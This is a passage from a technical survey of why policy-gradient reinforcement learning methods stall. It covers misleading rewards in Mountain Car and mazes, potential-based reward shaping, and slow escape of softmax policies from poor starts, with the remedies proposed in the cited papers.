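A short derivation shows what this does to an idealized Gaussian policy that has not reached the flag. Suppose the policy draws every push from the same distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $a^2$ is then $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, so the expected reward per step and its derivatives are

$$R = -0.1(\mu^2+\sigma^2), \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial \mu} = -0.2\mu, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial \sigma} = -0.2\sigma.$$

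Gradient ascent moves both parameters toward zero, which weakens the average push and reduces the random variation in the pushes. The policy can find the flag only through that variation. The derivation ignores the limits on the size of a push and assumes that the policy doesn't react to position or velocity. A real policy does react, but the fuel penalty still favors smaller pushes in every state.

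Losing some of the noise can sharply reduce the car's chance of climbing high. Near the bottom of the valley, the car swings like a weight on a spring, and random pushes give it energy in proportion to $\sigma^2$. By a rough calculation for such a system, the chance of gaining enough energy to reach a given height is about $e^{-c/\sigma^2}$, where $c$ depends on the height and the episode's length. If the chance starts at 10% per episode, halving $\sigma$ cuts it to 0.01%.

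The outcome therefore depends on whether the car reaches the flag before its pushes become too weak. With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, an episode that misses the flag returns about $-9$, and one that reaches it after 500 steps returns about 95. Because a success returns so much more than a failure, even one pulls the policy toward the pushes that produced it. But this policy must succeed in about 9% of its episodes before its average return beats standing still.

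Discounting reduces the value of the first successes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car at full throttle has to reach the flag within about 240 steps for the discounted reward to exceed the discounted fuel penalty. If it takes 300 steps, the episode has a lower discounted return than one in which the car never moves.

### A search that ignores the reward

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, measured how often a learner ever reaches the flag. They ran 1,000 trials of DDPG with noise added to the actions and 1,000 with noise added to the network's weights. They stopped a trial if the car had not reached the flag within 50,000 steps (at least 50 episodes). The car reached it in 22% of the trials with action noise and 42% of those with weight noise.

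Colas and colleagues compared DDPG with a search that ignores the reward. In its first stage, the search runs five policies with random parameters and records the range of positions each one covered, its furthest position and the energy it used. In the second stage, it picks random targets for those three numbers, takes the stored policy that came closest to each target, and runs a slightly altered copy. This search reached the flag in every trial. It needed 3,875 steps on average with a two-parameter policy and 3,773 with the same network as DDPG, so it typically succeeded in the first stage, with essentially random policies. DDPG, which follows the reward, usually fails at this task. Colas and colleagues attribute the difference to the fuel penalty, which drives DDPG's updates in the wrong direction before it has reached the flag.

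Network size made almost no difference, even though DDPG's network had more than 4,000 parameters. The random-walk formula in the previous section would predict a huge difference. According to Colas and colleagues, the important factor is the share of parameter settings that succeed.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the search both ignores the reward and starts each episode with an entirely new policy, which varies the car's behavior more than noise around one policy does. The gap between 22% and 42% shows that the kind of noise matters even when the reward is the same. In a separate comparison with 20 runs per condition, action noise that started strong and faded did better than constant noise, which fits the claim that an early success is decisive.

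Colas and colleagues also gave DDPG the search's stored experience. Its results on the car task improved only slightly and stayed below those of the search alone, so a lack of successful episodes was not DDPG's only problem there. Following the reward works well when the reward is informative from the beginning, as it is on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for speed at every step. The search alone did worst on that task, scoring 2,105 at the end of training, against 4,961 for DDPG with weight noise and 5,740 for the same DDPG started from the search's data.

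These experiments did not test TRPO or PPO, and the TRPO runs by Morere and colleagues used a car without a fuel charge. Both methods may well be more vulnerable than DDPG, because the fuel charge can shrink the learned spread of their actions as well as the average push. They also could not have used the data from the search, because they learn only from the current policy's episodes.

### Where the idea of deception comes from

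The term "deceptive" comes from research on genetic algorithms. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) trace it to David Goldberg, who used it in 1987 for problems where combining good small pieces of a solution does not lead to the best whole. Lehman and Stanley used it more loosely, for any problem where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective will not reach it in a reasonable time. Their example is the Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart is the direct approach, but it achieves nothing. The first step to getting free is to push them together, which seems to make things worse.

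Their definition cannot by itself explain why an algorithm fails, because it includes failure, and it covers flat rewards as well as misleading ones. Their maze experiments, first published in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), make the idea more precise.

Lehman and Stanley used an evolutionary algorithm with a population of 250 neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had 400 time steps to reach a goal, and the maze had dead ends that came close to it. The researchers compared three ways of selecting which networks reproduced. The first favored robots that finished close to the goal. The second, *novelty search*, favored robots that finished far from where others had finished, measured by the average distance to the 15 nearest finishing points. The third selected at random. Each run lasted up to 250,000 evaluations.

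| Selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the hard maze, a robot has to pass through areas that score much worse before it can reach the goal, and selecting for closeness to the goal did no better than selecting at random. In the medium maze, selecting for closeness clearly helped despite the dead ends, although novelty search reached the goal about three times faster. Deception is therefore a matter of degree, and a search can succeed despite some dead ends near the goal.

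How well novelty search works also depends on the environment. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could score as novel by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2.

There is reason to expect a policy-gradient method to do worse than an evolving population in a maze with a misleading reward, because it compares only small variations on what it already does, while evolution can compare very different behaviors.

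### Rewards for getting closer

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, ran that kind of test with PPO. They took tasks that reward an agent only for reaching a goal and made the reward dense by penalizing each episode that ends elsewhere by its final distance to the goal. An episode that ends at the goal earns 1, so reaching the goal is still the best outcome.

In a two-dimensional maze, PPO with this reward never reached the goal in any of five runs. It consistently learned to go to the end of a corridor at the top of the maze and stay there. It also failed when a simulated four-legged "ant" had to get around a U-shaped wall.

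Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two episodes from the same start toward the same goal and treats the end point of each as a place for the other to avoid. If an episode ends at $s$, its sibling ends at $\bar g$, and the goal is $g$, an episode that misses the goal earns

$$r' = \min\big[0,\; -d(s,g) + d(s,\bar g)\big],$$

where $d$ is distance. Suppose both episodes end in the same dead end, 3 units from the goal. Each earns −3. If one of them instead ends 5 units from the goal and 4 units from its sibling, it earns −1, and the sibling in the dead end earns 0. Episodes that spread out score better than episodes that pile up in one place, so the dead end stops being a stable resting point. The algorithm also leaves the closer episode out of the update unless it reached the goal or the two ended near each other. Once the policy reaches the goal reliably, the bonus and the distance cancel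 and only the original reward remains.

With this change, PPO solved the maze in all five runs. So the policy class and the learning algorithm could handle the task, and the distance reward had held PPO back, although the change also affects which episodes count. Two methods that reward curiosity and one that reuses failed episodes, all learning from the sparse reward, rarely or never found the goal in the same maze.

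The remedy works only if the experimenter can repeat an episode with the same goal. In the longest U-shaped mazes, where nearly every point on the route around is farther from the goal than the dead end, success also depended on carefully choosing how close together two sibling episodes must end for both to be used in training.

A distance reward can also mislead when no detour is necessary. In another task from Trott and colleagues, the agent moves around a 13-by-13 grid of dark pixels and switches pixels on or off to reproduce a picture. Each correct switch reduces the distance to the target picture, so the agent could improve steadily. PPO still made no progress, because an agent acting almost at random usually switches the wrong pixel. If the picture had ten lit pixels, a random switch on the dark grid would be right about 6% of the time. The agent quickly learned to stop switching. In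 a Minecraft building task, an agent with a similar reward stopped placing blocks within roughly 1,000 episodes.

Trott and colleagues rightly put "local optima" in quotation marks when they discuss the grid task. The stuck policy is probably not at a true local optimum, because it would score better if it switched the correct pixels slightly more often. At first, the network hardly distinguishes one pixel from another, and the gradient mostly reflects how good switching is on average. By the time the network could learn the difference, the policy has almost stopped switching pixels.

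### When the first direction decides

In *Reparameterized Policy Learning for Multimodal Trajectory Optimization*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied two simulated robot tasks in which the easy direction is not the right one. In AntPush, an ant robot has to get into a room behind a movable block, and its reward depends on its distance from a point in that room. It does best by going around to the left of the block and pushing it to the right, but agents often push the block forward or go right instead. In the cabinet task, a robot earns reward for reaching the nearest door handle, on the left, but it earns more for opening the right-hand door and succeeds only if it opens that door fully.

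The performance of several standard methods, each run at least five times with no exploration bonus, depended heavily on how a run started. An agent that first opened the wrong door or pushed the block the wrong way did not recover. The methods were soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the policy for staying random, and methods that learn a model of the environment. They did not include TRPO or PPO.

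Huang and colleagues blame the Gaussian policy, which can concentrate on only one way of acting at a time. Their method draws a random number at the start of each episode and feeds it to the policy, so that different episodes can follow different plans. It outperformed all the other methods on both tasks. One of those methods was nearly identical but lacked the random input, so the policy's form is a good explanation for the difference in performance.

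They also give a one-step example in which the agent does try the best action and the gradient still points the other way. A Gaussian policy starts at 0 with a spread wide enough to cover two peaks of reward, a higher one on the left and a lower one on the right. REINFORCE moves it right, because the expected reward on that side is greater. The formula for the gradient with respect to the mean explains why:

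$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \mu} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\, r(a)\right].$$

In an invented example with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, actions between −1.05 and −0.95 earn 3, actions between 0.5 and 1.5 earn 1, and all others earn nothing. The left peak contributes about −0.07 to the gradient and the right one about +0.22, so the mean moves right, toward a reward a third as large. The policy samples the better peak on about 2.4% of its tries, but the gradient weights each reward by how often it occurs. An algorithm that remembered its best action would choose the left peak once it had sampled it.

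### When shaping is safe

Adding extra reward to guide an agent is called *reward shaping*, and the distance reward is one example. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how shaping can go wrong when a soccer-playing agent earns a bonus for touching the ball. The agent may learn to touch the ball over and over instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell found the condition that rules this out, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a *potential*, and add

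$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The best policy for the new reward is then also best for the old one. The condition is also necessary, because any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless too.) A soccer agent that gained potential by touching the ball would lose it again by moving away.

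The proof takes one line. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets it out, the potentials at intermediate states cancel when the shaped rewards are added up, so an episode from $s_0$ to $s_T$ has the return

$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $G$ is the original return. The policy has no influence on the starting state, and the term for the final state vanishes if the episode goes on forever.

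In an episode that ends, the final potential term stays in the total shaping reward unless the designer sets the potential to zero there. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, without discounting. If the final term stays in, the shaping adds the starting distance minus the final distance, which is the reward of Trott and colleagues apart from a constant. This distance reward is misleading because the policy can increase it by finishing in a dead end near the goal. Setting the final potential to zero removes that incentive, but the total shaping reward then no longer favors finishing closer to the goal.

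*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proved that, for any potential $\Phi$, potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and can make its estimates noisier. From any state $s$ onward, shaping changes the expected return by $-\Phi(s)$ whatever the agent does next, and a change that depends only on the state drops out of the policy gradient. On the chain with $H = 20$, the gradient therefore stays at $3 \times 10^{-8}$. Any local optimum in the return also stays where it is. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy but does not make it easier for exact gradient ascent to reach.

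Shaping can still help a learner that relies on estimated values. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial $Q$ estimates include the potential. Shaping has a similar effect in TRPO or PPO with generalized advantage estimation. At first the value network predicts roughly zero, so the one-step error is $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and moves to states with higher potential look good. Once the network has learned the values under the shaped reward, which are the old values minus $\Phi$, the potentials cancel and the error is the same as without shaping. The potential therefore guides early learning, and how much it helps depends on how well the designer chose it. For the car in the valley, a potential based on closeness to the flag would at first discourage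 backing up the left slope, whereas one based on the car's total energy would encourage it.

Because shaping helps through the initial estimates, details that don't change the best policy can still affect learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping work better. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 100 lowers every shaped reward by 1. If an agent's estimates start at zero, actions it has tried then look worse than actions it hasn't, so it tries more new ones. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) warns that the choice of network and exploration method can keep an agent from reaching the best policy in a reasonable time, even though shaping preserves that policy in theory.

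Gupta and colleagues propose dropping the potential form. Their method learns how much weight to give the designer's extra reward by measuring how well the resulting policy does on the original reward. If the extra reward is misleading, its weight can fall to zero. The method still needs some policy to earn the original reward, because otherwise it has no basis for comparing weightings.

### Finding the reward and losing it again

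In the auction that Kumar and colleagues studied, where bids below 5 lose, policies collapse even though reward is easy to find and generally favors better bids. In a simplified one-step version, a winning bid $a$ for an item worth $v$ earns $v - a$, so the best bid is 5, right next to the bids that lose. Continuous Mountain Car has a similar sudden drop in reward, since the successful pushes with the smallest penalty for effort are only just strong enough.

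Following the exact gradient would keep the policy away from the edge. If the item is worth 15 and bids vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected payoff is highest at a mean of about 6, and below that the gradient points back up. The danger is a noisy update that is too large. About 98% of bids win at a mean of 6, but only about 3 in 100,000 win at a mean of 3. Kumar and colleagues collected 250 bids per update, so at a mean of 3 only about one batch in 125 would contain a win. One bad step can therefore take the policy over the edge, and it may be a very long time before any bid provides information about how to get back.

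In the experiments, each episode had five auctions, and at the end the agent received the value of what it had won. With the original network, REINFORCE collapsed early or stayed at a low reward at all three fixed learning rates, though at the lowest rate all three runs briefly improved first. Limiting the size of each parameter update kept the reward high in all three runs at every setting. Replacing the network's output function with a smoother one also prevented the collapse at suitable learning rates. These results are good evidence that oversized steps caused REINFORCE's failures, although the study covers only one environment, with three runs per setting.

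The actor-critic method was harder to fix. Even with both changes, two of three runs at the middle update size and all three at the largest improved substantially and then collapsed. Kumar and colleagues examined the critic in one run of the original version, near the point of collapse, in a state with two auctions left. Under the current policy, bids just below 5 were actually worth about 10 and bids just above 5 about 15. The critic's estimates implied values of about 0 and −5, so it ranked losing bids above winning ones. The critic's errors gave the policy a misleading signal even though the reward itself was not misleading.

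Kumar and colleagues left TRPO and PPO for future work. TRPO limits how much each update can change the policy, which should protect against the single bad step. With a KL limit of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.5, one update can move the mean bid by at most about 0.07. A fall from 6 to 3 would therefore take more than 40 updates in the same direction, and most of those batches would contain plenty of winning bids to correct the policy. The limit would help much less against a critic that ranks actions wrongly, because it can produce 40 such updates in a row.

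## Why a poor starting policy can take so long to recover

A policy-gradient method can stall even when every action earns a clear reward and the algorithm computes the gradient exactly. If the starting policy puts too little probability on the best actions, recovery can take thousands of updates, and in some problems more than any computer could run. The softmax function, which turns parameters into action probabilities, makes unlikely actions slow to learn.

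### How fast each action learns

The simplest case is a *bandit* problem, which has one state and one decision. Each action $a$ earns a fixed reward $r(a)$ and has its own parameter $\theta(a)$, and the policy chooses it with probability $\pi(a) = e^{\theta(a)}/\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}$. The expected return is $J = \sum_a \pi(a)r(a)$. Raising $\theta(a)$ slightly raises $\pi(a)$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and lowers the probability of every other action $b$ at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Weighting these changes by the rewards gives

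$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)r(a) - \pi(a)\sum_b \pi(b)r(b) = \pi(a)\,\big[r(a) - J\big].$$

The term in brackets is the action's advantage, so each action's parameter changes in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage. In a problem with many states, the change is also proportional to how often the policy visits the state, which gives $d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a)$.

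The probability of a rarely chosen action therefore rises slowly, however good the action is. More data would not help, because the factor $\pi(a)$ is part of the true gradient. Changing the parameter of a very unlikely action hardly changes what the agent does, so it hardly changes the return.

Suppose one action earns 1.0, the other earns 0.9, and the step size is 0.4. If the policy chooses the better action with probability $p$, each update raises that action's log-odds by $0.08\,p(1-p)$. The policy needs about 170 updates to reach $p = 50\%$ if it starts at 10%, 1,350 if it starts at 1%, and 12,700 if it starts at 0.1%.

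A policy is *saturated* when it puts nearly all its probability on one action. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) includes a similar result for language models whose answers count as successes, errors, or fallbacks that earn a smaller reward than successes. If one of these outcomes has probability $p$, the length of the gradient is at most proportional to $1-p$. A small gradient is harmless when the model nearly always succeeds, but the bound also applies when the model nearly always falls back.

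### Two similar starts

With three actions, the policy can also move toward the wrong one. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, used rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a step size of 0.4 and exact gradients. Starting from probabilities of (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. Starting from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

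The first update from the bad start already favors the runner-up. The expected return is 0.149, which gives these values:

| | Best action | Runner-up | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Starting probability | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 0.9400 |
| Advantage | 0.851 | 0.751 | −0.049 |
| Gradient | 0.0085 | 0.0376 | −0.0461 |
| Probability after one update | 0.0102 | 0.0516 | 0.9382 |

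The runner-up's advantage is slightly smaller, but its probability is five times as large, so its parameter rises more than four times as fast. The best action becomes a little more likely, but its probability falls relative to the runner-up's.

By a rough calculation, the return rises to about 0.89 in the first 200 updates. The best action's probability rises to about 3% as the worst action becomes less likely, then falls to about 0.4%, below its starting value, after about 1,900 updates.

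The worst action causes this fall, even though the policy rarely chooses it by then. Take a point along the way where the probabilities are (0.01, 0.97, 0.02). The worst action keeps the average reward down at 0.885, which gives the runner-up a small advantage of 0.015. Multiplied by a probability of 0.97, that is a gradient of 0.0146. The best action has an advantage of 0.115 but a gradient of only 0.0012. Near this corner, the best action gains on the runner-up only once it is at least

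$$\frac{0.9-0.1}{2\,(1.0-0.9)} = 4$$

times as likely as the worst action. At the bad start it is about a hundredth as likely.

The policy is on a plateau, because a small increase in the best action's parameter would raise the return at any point in the run. On a learning curve, though, thousands of updates at a return of about 0.9 would look like a local optimum.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, proved a lower bound on such delays. For any step size up to 1, there are starting policies that cannot escape a suboptimal action in fewer than

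$$\frac{C}{\Delta \times \pi_{\text{start}}(\text{best action})}$$

updates, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards and $C$ is a positive constant. A small gap makes the wait longer, but it also means that the agent loses less by waiting.

They also ran 20 trials on six-action problems with random rewards and random starting policies. In some trials, the policy quickly settled on the best action. In others, it took more than 30,000 updates to give that action a 99% probability. They report that larger steps and gradients rescaled to a fixed length also work poorly. Rescaling doesn't change the gradient's direction, so a policy at the bad start would still move toward the second-best action.

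### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact softmax gradient ascent converges to the best return if the steps are small enough and every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. For the one-state case, Mei and colleagues added a rate. With a step size of 0.4 and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap to the best return after $t$ updates is at most

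$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t},$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has during training. From the bad start, $c$ is about 0.004, so the formula guarantees a gap below 0.1 only after more than 600,000 updates. The formula is pessimistic here, but it correctly identifies the best action's lowest probability as the source of the trouble.

A uniform starting policy avoids most of the problem. From there, the best action's probability rises with every update, and the gap after $t$ updates is at most $5K^2/t$ for $K$ actions, or $45/t$ for three. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes a problem where gradient ascent from a uniform start still needs a number of updates proportional to $K$ to leave a suboptimal region.

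For problems with many states, the bound becomes

$$J^\star - J_t \;\le\; \frac{16\,|S|\,m^2}{c^2\,(1-\gamma)^6\,\mu_{\min}\,t}.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest starting probability of any state, and $m$ is the distribution mismatch coefficient, measured against the starting distribution. The constant $c$ is now the lowest probability of the best action in any state at any time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the term $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ alone is $10^{12}$.

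Mei and colleagues show why the requirement on starting states matters with an example in which no state leads to any other. If training never starts in one of these states, the gradient for that state is always zero and the policy there never improves. They left open whether the requirement is necessary when the states are connected.

In all these theorems, gradient ascent eventually succeeds. With one state, a uniform start keeps $c$ at $1/K$ or higher. With many states, the theorem guarantees only that $c$ is above zero, and $c$ can be extremely small even if the starting policy is uniform.

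### How one state delays the next

The value of an early action depends on what the policy does later. As the later choices improve, the gradient for the early action may reverse, and the policy has to undo what it has learned. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, proved that this unlearning is slow. They start with two equally likely actions, make $n$ updates that favor one of them, and then swap the rewards. Returning to even odds takes more than $n$ updates because the gradient shrinks as the policy moves away from even odds, so each step back is smaller than the step it has to undo. If the step size decays as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the return takes at least $3n - 4\sqrt{n} + 1$ updates, or 29,601 for $n = 10{,}000$.

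They then imagine a row of $|S|$ states where each state's gradient points the wrong way until the next state has been corrected. Correcting the whole row takes at least $2^{|S|-1}$ updates, which is over 500,000 for 20 states. They acknowledge that this example "makes things look worse than they really are", partly because it would need rewards as large as $2^{|S|-1}$.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, found a similar effect with rewards between −1 and 1. The gradients are exact, the starting policy is uniform, and training is equally likely to start in any state. No state has more than three actions. For some problems of this kind, softmax gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ needs at least

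$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring the average gap to the best return down to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed positive constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to look.

Their problem uses a numbered chain of states. In state 1, the right action earns about 1 and the wrong one about −1. From each state numbered 3 or higher, the agent can *stop* and collect about 0.5, or *continue* down the chain for no immediate reward. It can also *gamble*, which pays about 0.5 and usually ends the episode, but has a small chance of moving the agent further down the chain. The best policy always continues and earns close to 1.

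The delay builds up as follows.

1. At the start, the policy picks randomly in state 1, so reaching that state is worth about zero on average. Stopping in state 3 really is better than continuing, and the gradient lowers the probability of continuing.

2. State 1 takes a number of updates proportional to $|S|/\eta$ to learn. The problem contains many identical copies of it, and the agent visits each copy rarely, so the gradient in each is small.

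3. Call that number $T$. By then, the probability of continuing in state 3 has fallen roughly in proportion to $1/T$.

4. Once the states further down have improved, the gamble becomes better than stopping. It is also far more likely than continuing, so it takes over, just as the runner-up does in the three-action example. The probability of continuing falls further, roughly in proportion to $1/T^{1.5}$.

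5. Continuing is now the best action, but raising such a small probability takes a number of updates proportional to $T^{1.5}$. State 5 has to wait for state 3 in the same way, and so on up the chain.

Leaving out the constants, if state 1 takes a million updates, state 3 takes a billion and state 5 about 30 trillion.

A good mix of starting states helps gradient ascent on the action probabilities, but it does not prevent slow recovery with a softmax policy. Li and colleagues use such a mix, and the softmax version is still slow because its gradient multiplies each action's advantage by the action's probability.

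The problem meets all the conditions of the global convergence theorem, so softmax gradient ascent eventually reaches the best policy, but it remains stuck for any practical number of updates. A method can therefore be proven to converge globally and still spend an entire training run on a plateau.

The lower bound is a worst case for very large problems, so ordinary tasks need not behave this way. It requires a discount factor above 0.96 and a number of states at least proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$, which is $10^{12}$ times an unstated constant when $\gamma = 0.99$.

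Tests on small problems suggest that a milder form of the effect is common enough to matter. Laroche and Tachet des Combes used chains where the agent can walk to a large final reward or leave early for a smaller one. In one version with only seven states, they added a worthless third action to recreate the trap from the three-action example. Softmax policy gradient was very slow to find the path to the large reward. These agents learned from samples, so slow optimization may not explain all of the delay.

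### Updates that escape sooner

A saturated policy can result from unlucky initialization. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, point out that it can also result from training on a different task first, a change in the environment or noisy updates. Several methods help a policy escape sooner.

**The natural gradient** removes the action's probability from the update, so each parameter's change depends only on its action's advantage. At the bad start, each update then raises the best action's parameter by 0.851 times the step size and the runner-up's by 0.751 times. With a step size of 0.4, the two actions are equally likely after about 40 updates. The number of updates the theory requires also does not depend on the number of states. Li and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why TRPO and PPO do well in practice. The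 argument fits TRPO better than PPO, which takes ordinary gradient steps. It also assumes exact advantages, which neither algorithm has.

**The escort transform** replaces the softmax function. Mei and colleagues proposed it in their paper on softmax's "gravitational pull". The policy's probabilities become

$$\pi(a) = \frac{|\theta(a)|^q}{\sum_b |\theta(b)|^q}, \qquad q \ge 1,$$

and the gradient contains $\pi(a)^{1-1/q}$ in place of $\pi(a)$. With $q = 2$, an action with a probability of 1% has a factor of 0.1 in its gradient instead of 0.01. For small steps, the odds between two actions then change in proportion to the difference in their advantages, so the best action gains on the runner-up immediately.

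The escort versions also have a lower upper bound on the remaining gap. If there are three actions and the probability of the best one never falls below 1%, the bound is $10{,}000/t$ for softmax, about $1{,}560/t$ for $q = 2$ and $27/t$ for $q = 1$. In a test with rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, softmax got stuck on a plateau, but the escort versions did not.

Escort's disadvantage is that it can be unstable, because an action is least likely when its parameter is zero, and a step past zero makes a bad action more likely again. Laroche and Tachet des Combes found that escort did much better than softmax on the seven-state problem but diverged at high learning rates. On the chains without the worthless action, it was about as slow as softmax. This fits their view that escort weakens the pull of bad actions but is still slow to undo what it has learned.

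**The alternate estimator** of Garg and colleagues keeps the softmax policy and changes how the algorithm estimates the gradient from samples. After action $A$ earns reward $R$, the two methods change each parameter $\theta(a)$ in proportion to

$$\text{standard: } (R-b)\big(\mathbb 1[a=A]-\pi(a)\big), \qquad \text{alternate: } (R-b)\,\mathbb 1[a=A],$$

where $b$ is an estimate of the average reward and $\mathbb 1[a=A]$ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. If $b$ is exactly right, both average to the true gradient. They differ in their noise. When a saturated policy picks its favorite action, the standard update is almost zero whatever the reward. The alternate update is not, so random variation in the reward moves the parameter up and down until the policy tries something else.

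Garg and colleagues tested recovery from a poor starting policy using three actions with average rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and added random noise to each reward. The policy initially chose the best action with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Within 1,000 steps, it learned good behavior with the alternate estimator but learned nothing with the standard estimator or the exact gradient. Without the noise, every method failed.

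Errors in $b$ can also help. If $b$ is higher than every reward, an action loses probability each time the policy tries it. The policy tries the most likely action most often, so it spreads out. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and $b$ fixed at 4, the average update leads to probabilities of about 18%, 27% and 55%. But if $b$ is too low, the policy reinforces whatever it tries. When $b$ started at −4, the alternate estimator did worse than the standard one, even from a uniform policy.

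Garg and colleagues swapped the left and right actions halfway through training on a version of the car-in-the-valley task. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the alternate estimator recovered and the standard one never did. The value estimate still predicted the old, better returns, so it was too high, and this spread the policy's probability more evenly across actions. Adding a bonus for random behavior did not seem to help the standard estimator. The difference between the estimators was smaller on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm. Garg and colleagues did not test PPO, and they note that averaging over large batches would remove much of the useful noise.

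**Delightful Policy Gradient** reduces the influence of bad actions. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, multiply each action's term in the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1,

$$w(a) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{A(a)\times(-\log \pi(a))}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ is a temperature setting. Rare actions with negative advantages get a weight near zero. In the limit of zero temperature, the update ignores every action with a negative advantage.

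At the point (0.01, 0.97, 0.02) in the three-action example, the ordinary gradient raises the runner-up's parameter by 0.0146 times the step size and the best action's by only 0.0012 times the step size, so the best action becomes less likely. The zero-temperature version makes the best action more likely, because it lowers the runner-up's parameter by 0.0007 times the step size and raises the best action's by 0.0010 times the step size.

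Mei and Osband describe their bound on the escape time as logarithmic in how unlikely the best action is compared with the favorite. The full bound is

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta_j\,\varepsilon_0}\,\log\frac{\pi_0(\text{favorite})}{\pi_0(\text{best})},$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the reward gap between these two actions and $\varepsilon_0$ is the starting probability of everything except the favorite. It covers only the time until the best action catches up or the policy leaves the area near the favorite. Because of the $1/\varepsilon_0$ term, the bound still becomes very large for a highly saturated policy. With only two actions, the zero-temperature update is almost the same as the ordinary one near saturation, and so is the wait. The method removes the harm done by worse actions, but the best action still learns in proportion to its own probability.

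The experiments fit this reading. Mei and Osband started a three-action policy with almost all its probability on the second-best action, then shrank the reward gap between that action and the best one from 0.5 to 0.01. The escape time grew nearly in proportion to the inverse of the gap with the new method and considerably faster with the ordinary gradient. They also trained a neural network to label every handwritten digit with the same wrong number, then let it learn from rewards for 10,000 steps. More of this initial training raised the ordinary method's final error but left the new method's about the same.

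Ignoring bad outcomes can also make a policy get stuck in a new way. In another of their examples, a policy must take an action with the same probability $p$ in two equally likely situations. The action earns 10 in one and loses 100 in the other, so the best choice is $p = 0$. The ordinary gradient reaches $p = 0$, but the zero-temperature version settles at $p = 1/11$, where the agent loses about 4 per episode on average.

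## How TRPO and PPO updates lock in early choices

In theory, TRPO should avoid both the vanishing gradient on the chain and the slow recovery from a poor start, because it follows the natural gradient. Agarwal and colleagues proved that natural-gradient ascent with exact advantages comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return after at most

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\epsilon}$$

updates. The result covers softmax policies with one parameter per state and action that start from equal probabilities, and it needs a large enough step size. The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, or on the distribution mismatch coefficient. On the chain with $H = 20$, it guarantees a return within 0.1 of the best after 8,820 updates. By then, plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 would have barely changed the policy.

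Yet TRPO and PPO often get stuck on poor policies. The theorem assumes exact advantages for every action in every state, including those the algorithm has never sampled. When the algorithm has to estimate advantages from its own episodes, its updates can lock in whatever the policy happened to do first.

### Why exact advantages matter so much

The natural gradient cancels both factors that slow plain gradient ascent, the visitation of the state and the probability of the action, because the Fisher matrix contains the same factors. The update becomes

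$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\frac{e^{\,\eta A^\pi(s,a)/(1-\gamma)}}{Z(s)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

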